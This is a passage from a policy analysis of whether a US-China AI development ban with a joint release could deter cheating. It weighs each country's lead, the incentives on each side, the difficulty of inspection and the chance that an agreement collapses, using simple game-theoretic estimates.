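The most serious weakness is that skipping a wait becomes more valuable as AI gets better at research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. If the pace doubled again, a company would make twice as much progress in the same 60 days. A company that expected its next model to decide the contest would not care about later waits, so it would be in the same position as a government in the last year of a ban. The agency would therefore have to lengthen the wait as research sped up, before any company reached that point.

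An American rule would not bind Chinese companies either. A four-month delay would use up more than half of a seven-month American lead, although Kokotajlo expects slower American research to slow China too, because Chinese companies copy so much of it. Lifland argues that making the risk very small will probably take many years of slowdown, which would require a deal with China because the American lead is far too short.

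### Whether the leader would accept parity

In a joint release on equal terms, the leading country gives up its lead. Suppose the United States expects 3 from a race instead of 1, because it is ahead. It then loses only 1 if the release falls through, so δ has to be at least 0.7 to deter it from cheating. If it expects more than 3.3, no amount of patience will deter it, and it might not sign in the first place.

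Friedman thinks this is the central flaw in Plan A. China would gain time to catch up and access to the best algorithms, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Davidson is broadly sympathetic to the plan but worries that if the deal collapsed after China had caught up, China would be much better placed to win the race than it is today.

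*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether China would want the deal either. China trails in AI models by about eight months but leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else, and it may not believe that an eight-month lead in AI could be decisive. Kokotajlo accepted that this would weaken China's reasons to sign, but added that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, since the country that is falling behind usually does.

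Friedman recommends starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. Kokotajlo has moved somewhat in this direction and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and approach China afterwards, partly because many Americans already want such rules whatever other countries do. But these smaller agreements would not provide a joint release, so they would do little to protect a ban that was about to end.

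A release also needs at least as much trust as the ban. Inspectors would have to tell permitted research from forbidden research in the same building. Davidson warns that a cheater could use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the inspections, and suggests that developers everywhere should train their systems to refuse such work. Kokotajlo proposes publishing research activity as it happens, because a company audited once a month could break the rules unobserved between visits.

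A joint release may protect the ban even if it has a substantial chance of collapsing. Friedman cites the Plan A team's own estimate of a roughly 48 per cent chance that their agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If a release had the same chance of turning into a race worth 1, cheating under the ban would risk an expected 1.56 instead of 3, and δ would have to be at least 0.45 to deter it. Davidson fears that a collapse during the release might be worse than an immediate race, because of the computing power built up by then. If such a collapse were worth 0, δ would have to be about 0.65, and a release with less than a 43 per cent chance of holding would not deter anyone from cheating.
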